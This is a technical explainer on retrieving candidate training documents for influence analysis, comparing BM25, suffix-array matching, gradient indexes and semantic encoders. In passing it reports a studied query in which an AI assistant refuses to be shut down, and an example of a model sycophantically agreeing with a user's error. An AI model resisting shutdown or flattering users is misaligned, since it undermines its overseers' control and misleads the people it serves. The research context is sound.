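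The table compares their results for OLMo2-1B with those for BERT. Anders and colleagues counted the 100 most influential documents for each query. Grosse and colleagues used a set of 10,000 candidates. The last row shows how a set of that size would compare with C4, the corpus of 365 million web passages that Chang and colleagues searched with TrackStar.

| Model and search method | Candidates | Share of the dataset | Candidate recall |
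|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, nearest neighbours | 50,000 of 390,000 | 12.8% | About 60% |
| BERT, nearest neighbours | 5,000 of 390,000 | 1.3% | About 20% |
| OLMo2-1B, BM25 | 20,000 of 100,000 | 20% | About 65% |
| OLMo2-1B, BM25 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | 28% |
| OLMo2-1B, BM25 | 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% | 11% |
| Hypothetical search of C4 | 10,000 of 365 million | 0.003% | Unknown |

Choosing documents at random would give a recall equal to the share of the dataset kept, so both searches did much better than chance. But BM25 still missed about a third of the influential documents when it kept a fifth of the dataset. Keeping 1% of C4 would leave 3.65 million candidates per query, which is too many for a method intended to save computation.

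Recall for 10,000 candidates from C4 is not necessarily close to zero, because a larger corpus contains more documents that closely match the query, and some of them may replace less similar documents among the most influential. If most of the influential documents are close matches, a fixed number of candidates could be enough for a corpus of any size. If most are only loosely related to the query, the number would have to grow with the corpus. The two experiments don't show which is the case, and there appears to be no published measurement of candidate recall on a full pretraining corpus. Measuring it would require scoring every document's influence, which the search avoids.

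Anders and colleagues also found that agreement between the two rankings varied widely around these averages, from almost complete for some queries to none for others. Agreement also depended on the influence method. BM25 and EK-FAC had 11% of their top 100 documents in common, but the overlap was only 1% when plain gradients replaced EK-FAC. The same search can therefore have good or poor recall depending on what the second stage measures.

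The relationship between the rankings was also lopsided. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential documents were in BM25's top 1,000. The difference was larger when Anders and colleagues mixed the top 100 documents from one method with 100 random ones and tested how well the other method's scores separated the two groups. Influence scores ranked a top BM25 document above a random one 83% of the time, but BM25 scores ranked a highly influential document above a random one only 63% of the time (chance is 50%). Close matches are fairly often influential, but candidate recall depends on whether influential documents are close matches, and that relationship is weaker. The 63% may be a little low, because the test pooled scores from different queries and BM25 scores tend to be higher for long queries.

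### Two objections to filtering by words

In some of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues used a method closely related to BM25 to select the 10,000 best-matching sequences for each query. They reasoned that a relevant sequence should share at least some tokens with the query. The results were often informative, but the researchers had two objections to the filter.

Narrowing the corpus before scoring makes queries hard to compare. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have drawn on different parts of its training data, or the search may have returned different candidates. The final rankings don't show which of these explains the difference.

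The other objection is that the filter hides abstract generalisation, where a model learns from text that has a similar theme but few of the same words. Grosse and colleagues found signs of this for the query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences from an unfiltered search included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why its human colleagues have to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. These share the query's theme of wanting to carry on, but little of its wording. A word filter would have favoured sequences with matching words for both models, and could have hidden the difference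 between them.

### Sharing the cost between queries

As an alternative, Grosse and colleagues used query batching. The gradient of a training example does not depend on the query, so one pass through the training data is enough to score the examples against many queries. The program computes each training gradient, takes its dot product with the stored vector H⁻¹ g(q) for every query, and discards the gradient before moving to the next example.

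Storing many query vectors takes a lot of memory, because each has one entry for every model parameter under study. Grosse and colleagues compressed them by storing each layer's part as a sum of a few products, each a column vector times a row vector. A layer's gradient is a matrix to which each token contributes one such product, so its rank, the smallest number of products needed to build it, is at most the number of tokens. Multiplying by the inverse curvature removes this guarantee, but they found that 32 products still reproduced the influence scores with negligible error. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this takes 640,000 numbers instead of 100 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory together.

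With 100 queries in a batch, each accounts for a hundredth of the compute used in a pass. But the batch has to be complete before the pass begins, so any follow-up question prompted by the results needs another pass. Even a single pass over a full pretraining corpus required too much compute for Grosse and colleagues, who searched only part of it and expected that they had missed some sequences more influential than those they found.

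### Sampling the corpus

Ruis and colleagues combined batching with sampling. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and drew 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining data. The sample included several examples from each training batch, so it covered the whole course of training in roughly the original proportions. They scored every document for about 80 queries per model, half factual questions and half mathematical problems.

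A sample like this avoids both objections to the word filter, since every query has the same candidates and their wording plays no part in the selection. Ruis and colleagues could therefore compare a document's influence across queries. They found, for example, that a document that strongly influenced one problem about the slope of a line tended to strongly influence others of the same type. With a separate candidate set for each query, they could have compared two queries only on the documents in both sets.

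Sampling is much less useful for finding individual documents, because the expected recall of a random sample is the fraction of the corpus it covers. A random sample of five million documents from a corpus the size of C4 would contain, on average, between one and two of the 100 most influential documents for a query, and about a quarter of the time it would contain none. Ruis and colleagues found that the total influence of the sampled documents varied more between factual questions than between mathematical ones, which suggests that the factual answers depended more on a few documents that a sample might or might not include.

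### Storing a gradient for every example

One can also store the training gradients so that later queries don't need another pass through the training data. Full gradients for C4 and a model with 8 billion parameters would take almost 6 million terabytes at two bytes per number. According to Grosse and colleagues, loading full gradients from disk is also slower than recomputing them. A gradient index therefore stores a compressed version of each gradient.

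Chang and colleagues built such an index for C4 with TrackStar, which reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. The storage needed is

365,000,000 × 65,536 ≈ 23.9 trillion numbers

or about 48 terabytes at two bytes per number. Chang and colleagues report 87 terabytes, which fits four bytes per number if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes. C4 has about 160 billion tokens, so the index holds roughly 150 numbers for each token of text. In return, they could score every passage for thousands of queries without any filter.

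An index of compressed gradients covers every training example, but the compression makes scores less accurate. For their largest model, Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per gradient because of memory limits, although results were still improving. *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* by Lin, Long and colleagues (2024) presents RapidIn, a system that compresses gradients by a factor of more than 200,000 and can then scan all of them for a new query within minutes. Its two stages, caching and retrieval, both use gradients, and it has no candidate set.

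### How LoRIF shrinks the index

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage needed for projected gradients. After random projection, the gradient for one layer is a small matrix, and earlier methods store all of its entries. LoRIF approximates the matrix as the product of a column vector and a row vector, and stores only these two. A 32 by 32 matrix then takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024, and a 128 by 128 matrix takes 256 instead of 16,384, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

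The approximation works because a few patterns tend to dominate each gradient. It loses some detail, but Li and colleagues found that, for the same amount of storage, larger projected matrices worked better than more precise copies of small ones. They also reduced the memory needed for curvature by keeping only the strongest directions in each layer.

The table shows results for Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, using its supervised fine-tuning data and 1,000 queries. LoGRA is an earlier method that stores the whole projected matrix. The tail-patch score is the average rise in the probability of an output after one extra training step on the method's highest-ranked examples.

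| Method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| LoRIF, larger projection | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |

With the same projection, LoRIF needs about a twentieth of the storage, and the small fall in the tail-patch score is within the margin of error. If the ratio were the same for C4, the index would shrink from 48 terabytes to about 2.4, but this is untested because Li and colleagues used at most 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. LoRIF also reduces only the amount of gradient data to store and read, so each gradient must still be computed once.

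LoRIF is also less accurate than a full calculation. On GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues compared predicted influence with the behaviour of models retrained on different subsets of the data. The correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients without projecting them, and at best 0.34 for LoRIF. But EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, while LoRIF took less than five minutes, excluding the time to build its index.

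A simplified version of LoRIF can quickly calculate gradients for every example in a post-training dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, dropped LoRIF's curvature correction and calculated gradients only for the network's last four blocks of layers. They wanted to rank examples for removal, so they didn't need accurate estimates of each one's effect. They processed all 939,343 examples of the post-training dataset Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight graphics processors. At the same speed, a corpus with as many examples as C4 would take about 16 days.

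### Why a small pool can flatter a scorer

Narrowing also affects how researchers judge influence methods. TRAK's MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors to 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences, even though the method and task were the same.

The larger number of distractors explains much of the fall. If a scorer ranks the correct sentence above 99% of the distractors, about three out of 300 will still come ahead of it, so it ends up around fourth. With 19.6 million distractors, about 196,000 will come ahead of it, and nobody will read that far.

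The larger pool also exposed specific faults in TRAK. Chang and colleagues attribute its poor result largely to the type of gradient it uses and to its lack of unit normalisation, which lets texts with unusually large gradients rank too highly. A set of 300 may contain no such texts, but 19.6 million sentences will include many. TrackStar, which corrects for this, had an MRR of 0.365 on the same sentences, so not every gradient method fails on a large pool.

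Some tests are easier because the candidate pool is guaranteed to contain the answer. *Select or Project* used BM25 to choose five candidates for each rewritten example, which cut the number of gradient comparisons by more than 99%. The five always included the original by design, so candidate recall was 100%. The near-perfect accuracy on paraphrased examples therefore applies only to the gradient comparison stage. A complete pipeline would be as accurate only if its search reliably found the original, which is likely for close paraphrases but much less likely for text that influenced the model in other ways.

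Selecting candidates for their similarity to the query can also make a pipeline's output look better than it is, because even a random ordering of them would put plausible documents at the top. Checking whether the influence method contributes anything requires comparing its ranking with the search engine's ranking or a random one, using retraining or some other test of the documents' effects.

### When narrowing is worth its cost

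The four approaches need different amounts of computation and fail in different ways.

| Approach | Training gradients to compute | Work for a later query | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then score | k per query | k more gradients | Influential examples that don't resemble the query |
| Query batching | The whole corpus, once per batch | Another pass | Little, if the whole corpus is affordable |
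| Random sample | The sample, once per batch | Another pass through the sample | Most individual examples |
| Gradient index | The whole corpus, once | Reading the index | Accuracy, through compression |

The number of queries determines whether searching for candidates first takes less computation than indexing the whole corpus. With 10,000 candidates per query, 36,500 queries would need as many gradients as one pass through the 365 million passages of C4, so an investigator with a few dozen queries about pretraining data will save a lot of computation by searching first. For the Tulu 3 dataset, the break-even point is only 94 queries, and Reddy and colleagues' method processes the whole dataset in about an hour. Since a search can miss relevant examples, it makes little sense to use one there unless the investigator needs the more accurate scores that EK-FAC can give to a small set of candidates.

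Searching the corpus for candidates before scoring is reasonable for someone who wants a few training examples that plausibly contributed to an error and will test them by removing them and retraining. It is a poor basis for claims that depend on the rest of the corpus, such as that a behaviour has no source in the training data or that a model relies on text with the same wording as its output.

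An investigator can roughly estimate what a search has missed by also scoring a random sample of the corpus. In a sample of 100,000 passages from C4, each represents about 3,650 in the full corpus. If two of them have a higher influence score than the tenth-best candidate, the corpus probably contains about 7,300 passages that score higher, and the search has failed badly. If none does, the result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because at 95% confidence as many as 11,000 such passages could still be missing.

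## Finding candidates by shared words

Lexical retrieval ranks training documents by the words or strings they share with the query. It uses only text, so it needs no access to the model or its gradients. The standard ranking formula is BM25, which search engines used long before anyone applied it to training data.

### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 scores each query word separately and adds up the results:

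score(q, d) = sum over words t in q of w(t) × f / (f + K)

Here w(t) is the rarity weight of word t, f is the number of times t occurs in document d, and K grows with the document's length.

The rarity weight depends on how many of the corpus's N documents contain the word. If n of them do, then

w(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The original formula lacks the "1 +", so it gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half of the documents. A document would then lose points for containing "in". *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), a paper on automated search, uses the version from Lucene, a popular search library, where the added 1 keeps every weight above zero.

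The fraction f / (f + K) makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before. In a document of average length with K = 1.5, one occurrence contributes 40% of the word's rarity weight, two contribute 57%, four contribute 73% and ten contribute 87%. The contribution stays below 100% however often the word appears, so a page cannot reach the top of the ranking by repeating one word.

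K also corrects for length:

K = k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length)

A long document's extra matches mean little if it is just wordy, but they could be genuine if it covers more subjects. The setting b allows for both possibilities by controlling how much the score is corrected for document length, from no correction at b = 0 to full correction at b = 1. Common choices are 0.75 for b and between 1.2 and 2 for k₁.

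### Scoring the six documents

In a corpus of only six documents, "born" would be as rare as "Curie", since each occurs in two of them. Suppose instead that the toy documents belong to a corpus of a million, with an average length of 100 words. For the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", invented counts give these weights:

| Word | Documents containing it | Rarity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | 200 | 8.51 |
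| Warsaw | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| Marie | 5,000 | 5.30 |
| born | 40,000 | 3.22 |
| was | 500,000 | 0.69 |
| in | 900,000 | 0.11 |

With k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, "Curie" adds 8.51 × 0.68 = 5.8 to the score of document A, which has eight words. It adds only slightly more, 6.2, to the score of the page on Curie's research, which has 100 words and contains her surname four times. The last column of the next table is calculated without repetition or length.

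| | Document | Words | Query words it contains | BM25 | Presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Curie was born in Warsaw | 8 | All six, "in" twice | 16.9 | 24.7 |
| C | Curie's research | 100 | Curie (4), in (3), was (2), Marie (1) | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| D | Districts of Warsaw | 100 | Warsaw (4), in (3) | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| E | Anna Nowak, born in Kraków | 6 | was, born, in | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| B | Paraphrase of the fact | 18 | in | 0.07 | 0.11 |
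| F | Mending a tyre | 50 | in | 0.05 | 0.11 |

B states the same fact as A but scores almost the same as the bicycle instructions. E, the second most influential document in the retraining example, ranks fourth.

Grosse and colleagues used the presence-only version to choose their 10,000 candidates. In their formula, each token of the query contributes

w(t) × (k₁ + 1) × x / (k₁ + x)

where x is 1 if the document contains the token and 0 if it does not. When x is 1, the fraction is (k₁ + 1) / (k₁ + 1), which equals 1, so the score is simply the sum of the rarity weights of the shared tokens. The value of k₁ makes no difference. The lack of a length correction hardly mattered, because all their training sequences were 512 tokens long. Ignoring repetition matters more, since a passage about Curie then gets no more credit for her name than a passage that mentions her once in a list of physicists.

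Other differences between versions of BM25 are usually minor. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) compared five versions on a standard collection of search tests, and with the same settings, their average scores for the quality of the top ten results ranged from 39.5 to 39.9 out of 100. How the software divides text into words had a larger effect. Reducing words to their stems, so that "bridges" matches "bridge", raised the average from 38.4 to 39.7, while removing very common words changed little because their weights are already low. Lù suspects that one program did worse because, instead of whole words, it matched the word pieces that language models use.

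### Exact matching over trillions of tokens

BM25 ignores word order, so "Warsaw was born in Marie Curie" would score the same as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Exact matching looks for the words in sequence. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so the software sorts the corpus in advance.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) did this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in the text to its end. The text "Anna was born in Kraków and Marie was born in Warsaw" has eleven suffixes, one starting at each word. Sorting them alphabetically puts suffixes that begin with the same words side by side, so "born in Kraków and Marie…" comes directly before "born in Warsaw". The suffix array stores only the starting positions of the sorted suffixes: 6, 1, 3, 9, 4, 10, 5, 7, 11, 2, 8.

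To find "born in", the software looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point, and repeats this with the remaining half. It only needs to find the first and last matching entries, since the distance between them gives the number of occurrences. Doubling the corpus adds one step, so a trillion tokens take about 40 steps.

The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 35 terabytes. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, one machine built the index in about two days, and counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index stays on disk, and searching it requires no graphics processor.

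A compressed version, infini-gram mini, works on a larger scale. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, reports an index that covers 83 terabytes of text but is less than half that size, although a search takes about a second. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the main source of pretraining data. An investigator can therefore look for likely sources even when a developer keeps its training data secret. A match shows that the text was on the web, but doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

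### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built on infini-gram, applies exact matching to a model's whole answer. Its search of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 has five steps.

1. It finds every maximal matching span, meaning a stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A span cannot continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
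2. It keeps the longest and rarest spans, up to a number equal to 5% of the tokens in the answer.
3. For each remaining span, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, with the prompt and the answer together as the query and the fetched documents as the corpus.

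In the toy corpus, the whole sentence about Curie matches A, so the first step discards "Curie was born in Warsaw" and every other shorter piece. Without A, this step would find only fragments, such as "Marie Curie" in C and "was born in" in E.

The first step takes the most work, because an answer of several hundred tokens contains tens of thousands of possible spans. OLMoTrace needs only one main search for each starting point. It looks up the text from that point to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains all of this text, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with the text, so comparing the text with both entries gives the longest match.

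For the second step, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the smallest products. If "was", "born" and "in" make up 1 in 100, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50 tokens, the product for "was born in" is 1 in 25 million. If "Marie" is 1 in 100,000 and "Curie" 1 in a million, the product for "Marie Curie" is 1 in 100 billion, so OLMoTrace would keep the name over the longer phrase. When Liu and colleagues switched from keeping the longest spans to using this measure, the share of first-place documents that were relevant rose from 57% to 64%.

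The measured response time was about 4.5 seconds on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. This covers only the first three steps, and most of it is spent reading from disk. Each starting point needs about 960 reads because the index is in 12 parts, and the disks can handle at most 80,000 reads a second.

Liu and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how relevant the documents were to the conversation, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). Its ratings of documents from an earlier version of the system had agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73).

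| | Average relevance (0 to 3) | Rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First document | 1.82 | 63.3% |
| Top five documents | 1.50 | 55.1% |

More than a third of the first-ranked documents were off topic, too broad, or too vague to judge. The ratings cover subject matter, not whether a document affected the answer.

### What a match implies about cause

Liu and colleagues search by shared words because they assume that documents that overlap with an output are likely to have influenced it. They do not test this assumption, and they still warn against reading a match as a cause. *Going beyond open data*, the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of the tool, is similarly careful, emphasising the word "may" when it describes where a model may have learned a sequence of words.

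In one of the announcement's examples, a model with 13 billion parameters wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, though its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same date in post-training examples, and Ai2 then removed text about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of a larger model. This is a good use of the tool, because the matches are specific and point to a fix. Retraining the original model without those examples and comparing the answers would have given stronger evidence that they caused the error.

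Another example is weaker. While solving a competition problem, a model correctly wrote out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The whole expression occurs several times in the training data. Ai2 suggests that the model could have memorised it, but a model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same line.

### Searching for a person or place under all its names

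Searching for a name by matching strings can return passages about something else with the same name and miss passages that use a different name. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team, the Buffalo Bills, and an article on the team will often call it "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with an index that labels each mention in English Wikipedia with the identification number of the person, place or thing it refers to. The football team and the city have different numbers, and "the Bills" gets the same number as "Buffalo" when both refer to the team.

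The labels come from three sources. Wikipedia's links identify some mentions. An entity-linking model uses context to match other names to entities. A coreference model then groups expressions such as "the team" and "their" with the name they stand for. The index covers about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the index on 1,000 entities and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each passage mentioned the right one. The index found more correct passages than string searches for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. Its precision, the share of retrieved passages that were correct, stayed above 97% even in long lists of results. Precision fell to 84% for string searches using each entity's main name, and to 27% for those that included all its known aliases and ignored capitalisation. Adding aliases widens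 a search but can bring in passages about other entities. For example, Buffalo's aliases include "City of Light", which is better known as a name for Paris.

Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on the same Wikipedia text and asked them factual questions. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, or how often people visited the subject's Wikipedia page. This is a correlation, but it suggests that passages mentioning both the subject and the answer are sensible candidates when tracing a fact.

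The labelling took eight graphics processors five days for 3.6 billion tokens. At that speed, they would need more than 17 years to label OLMo 2's training data. Ordinary web pages also lack Wikipedia's consistent links. Even this index would probably miss document B, because the coreference step can identify "the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" only if the same document also names her.

### The case for word search

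Word search is fast because a word's score in a document is the same for every query, so it can be calculated in advance. Lù's software stores these scores and answers a query by looking up its words and adding their scores. On a test with questions about Wikipedia, the software handled about 42 queries a second, compared with one every ten seconds for a popular alternative. EK-FAC needed about an hour per query in Anders and colleagues' experiment.

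It is also easy to see why a document ranks where it does. A, for example, ranks first mainly because of "Curie", "Warsaw" and "Marie". As *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* points out, one can check before searching whether a word occurs in the corpus, how many documents contain it and how much weight it will carry. One can then rewrite a search that is bound to fail before wasting influence calculations on its results.

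The same index works for every model trained on the corpus and for every saved checkpoint. It needs no training and can handle many languages. It works particularly well for rare names, where a single shared word can narrow a million documents to 200. But because the index doesn't depend on the model, two models that give the same answer get the same candidates, even if they learned it from different documents.

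BM25's reputation for tracing facts comes partly from tests that favour it. *DATE-LM* notes that the documents labelled correct in earlier benchmarks often share wording with the query, and it changes names in the training data to remove this advantage. Yu and colleagues instead add distracting documents with overlapping words.

### Hard cases

In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how paraphrasing affects BM25. They used it to search a pool of 10,000 training examples with 100 factual queries, then repeated the search after software had reworded the queries.

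| | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| First result correct | 83% | 62% |
| Top 10 results correct | 66% | 48% |
| Correct examples found in the top 25 | 52% | 42% |

Automatic paraphrases usually keep the names, which may be why BM25 still did fairly well. It did worse in B, which also replaces the names.

BM25 can also give high scores to passages that contradict the claim. In the toy example, "Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw" would score 17.0, slightly more than A, because it contains every query word and is one word shorter. "Marie Curie was born in Vienna" would score 12.4 and rank above C. Chen and colleagues tested this with a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, where one version of a passage supports a claim and another contradicts it. At the cut-off that gave BM25 its best overall result, 59% of the passages it returned supported the claim. Their own system,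 FASTTRACK, raised this figure to 88% by grouping the training examples by meaning and then having a language model check whether each candidate supports the claim.

For estimating influence, though, retrieving a document that contradicts the output can be useful. A document that places Curie's birth in Vienna may be an opponent of the output, and the second stage can't detect this if the document has already been filtered out.

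Translation removes most shared words, but names sometimes stay the same. The Polish sentence "Maria Curie urodziła się w Warszawie" shares only "Curie" with the query and would score 5.9, still ahead of D. A Russian version would score zero because it uses a different alphabet.

BM25 scores barely separate documents when the query contains only very common words. If the query is "Is there anything else I can help you with?", millions of documents contain most of its words, and small differences in length or repetition may decide their order. Exact matching works better here because a long phrase can be rare even when each of its words is common.

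Duplicates can also crowd out other documents. If 10,000 websites carry the same article about Curie, every copy gets the same score, and the copies could fill a candidate set of 10,000. OLMoTrace limits this by showing at most ten documents per span, but a random ten may all be copies of one page. Grouping identical documents before the search would leave room for others. The investigator would still need to keep the number of copies, because training on a text many times can have a larger effect than training on it once.

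The most serious problem with matching words is that some behaviours have no vocabulary of their own. If a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim about bridges, BM25 will return pages about bridges, because the query is full of words about them. But the cause may be fine-tuning conversations about cooking or tax in which the assistant agreed with users too easily.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) faces this problem when tracing why models say they are more or less sure of an answer. It selects candidates with BM25 and then scores them with a gradient method adapted from TracIn. The paper acknowledges that this restricts its influence estimates to examples with overlapping words. An example that taught the model to sound certain on an unrelated subject could easily be missed. Semantic retrieval can recognise a paraphrase or a translation,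 but it too may match the subject of a conversation instead of the way the assistant behaved.

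## Finding candidates by meaning

Semantic retrieval ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to the query, so it can find a document that shares almost no words with the query. It relies on an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Developers typically train an encoder on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, until the vectors of each pair are closer to each other than to those of unrelated texts.

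The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing a query with billions of vectors one at a time would be slow, so a nearest-neighbour index groups nearby vectors in advance and searches only the groups closest to the query. This can miss a few good matches. At 384 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, vectors for all of C4 would take about 280 gigabytes, compared with 48 terabytes for TrackStar's compressed gradients.

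The vectors can come from a general text encoder, from the hidden states of the model under study, or from an encoder trained to predict influence. The choice matters because texts that are close by one measure may be far apart by another.

### The six documents again

Suppose a general encoder gives the toy documents these similarities to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" (the numbers are invented):

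| | Document | Cosine similarity | Order by meaning | Order by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Paraphrase of the fact | 0.74 | 2 | 5 |
| C | Curie's research | 0.69 | 3 | 2 |
| D | Districts of Warsaw | 0.41 | 4 | 3 |
| E | Anna Nowak, born in Kraków | 0.38 | 5 | 4 |
| F | Mending a tyre | 0.03 | 6 | 6 |

The paraphrase rises from fifth place to second. The top three candidates now include both supporting documents, whereas BM25's top three included only one. Candidate recall for the two most influential documents, A and E, is still 1/2, and E has dropped a place. The model relied on E's sentence form, which is largely unrelated to E's topic.

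In a corpus of a million documents, many other pages would also be close to the query, including those about Curie's laboratory, her husband, other scientists from Warsaw and museums named after her. Most would not mention her birthplace. A page that wrongly gives her birthplace as Vienna would probably rank near the top too, since changing one city hardly alters the subject.

Encoders can also rank a page about the right person above the page that has the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles to build pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. Encoders such as Contriever and Dragon+ gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the answer at the start, used the exact spelling of a name or repeated the name. When a document without the answer had several of these advantages,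 even the best encoders ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. C contains Curie's surname four times, so it could rank above B for the same reason. The experiment concerned ordinary question answering, but a search for supporting documents faces the same problem.

### Long documents in one vector

An encoder has to summarise a whole document in one vector. If a long history of Poland mentions Curie's birthplace once, its vector will mostly reflect the rest of the book. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for automated research tools, reports that BM25 consistently beat encoders based on large language models when documents averaged about 13,400 tokens and the evidence was scattered. The encoders had done better than BM25 on an earlier benchmark, but its documents were half as long, and for 86.5% of its queries the answer appeared in the first 512 tokens of a correct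 document.

The usual remedy is to split documents into chunks, encode each one, and give the document the rank of its best chunk. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) tried this on papers about a social amoeba. For claims that a paper's abstract did not fully support, adding chunks of the full text raised the share of queries with the right paper in the top 1,000 from 78% to 97%. The baseline used only abstracts, so the gain comes from having more text as well as from splitting it. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) indexed single statements instead. For the same number of retrieved words, these contained the answer more often than sentences or passages did, though the advantage shrank as the number of words grew.

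All of this advice comes from ordinary search. In attribution, the investigator should still score the original training example for influence, because the model trained on the whole example, not the chunk.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical limit that splitting doesn't remove. The length of the vectors restricts how many different sets of k documents a search can return as its top k, whatever the query. The paper introduces a deliberately simple dataset, LIMIT, on which even leading encoders fail. According to *Latent Terms* (2026), BM25 finds between 94% and 99% of the correct documents in LIMIT, depending on the cut-off.

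### Similarity inside the studied model

A language model produces its own vectors, called hidden states, as it processes text. Each layer passes one vector per token to the next layer. To get a single vector for a document, researchers take the final layer's vector for the last token or average the vectors for all the tokens. FastIF chose its candidates using document vectors of this kind.

Hidden states differ between models, unlike BM25 scores and the vectors of a general encoder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore uses the model's own encoder, so that similarity scores reflect how that model represents text. This requires a forward pass through the full model for every document, but it still takes less time than computing a gradient, which also needs a backward pass.

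Hidden-state similarity easily beat influence functions in Li, Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. But those tests scored methods on finding examples of the same class as the query, which similarity is good at. Hidden-state similarity did much worse when Sun and colleagues compared it with the measured effects of training.

### AirRep: an encoder trained to predict influence

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, started with GTE-Small, a general encoder with 30 million parameters, and retrained it to predict how training data affect a model. They call the result AirRep. Its training signal comes from thousands of small experiments:

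1. Draw 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each from fine-tuning data.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each subset.
3. Measure each copy's loss on a set of held-out queries.
4. Train the encoder to give a higher score to the subsets that led to a lower loss on each query.

The last step works on pairs of subsets. If subset S₁ led to a lower loss than S₂, the encoder's own training loss for that pair is

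−w log σ(f₁ − f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the predicted scores and σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when f₁ is well above f₂. The weight w grows with the measured difference, up to a limit, and is zero when the two results are nearly equal, since chance could then have decided their order.

AirRep scores a single example by the dot product of its vector and the query's vector. To score a subset, it first averages the examples' vectors, giving more weight to examples with large positive or negative scores. Unlike influence functions, it therefore does not assume that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence.

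To test the encoder, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 new subsets of each dataset and correlated the measured losses with each method's predictions. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. LoGra is the curvature-corrected gradient method that LoRIF later compressed, and TF-IDF is a word-matching method related to BM25.

| Method | Average | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
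|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 18.5 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 |
| TF-IDF | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 24.9 |
| Hidden states | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| GTE-Small | 7.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 |
| AirRep | 26.2 | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 |

The general encoder predicted almost nothing on three of the datasets but matched LoGra on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and harmful answers. Harmful text is probably easy to recognise from its content, so similarity of meaning predicts well there.

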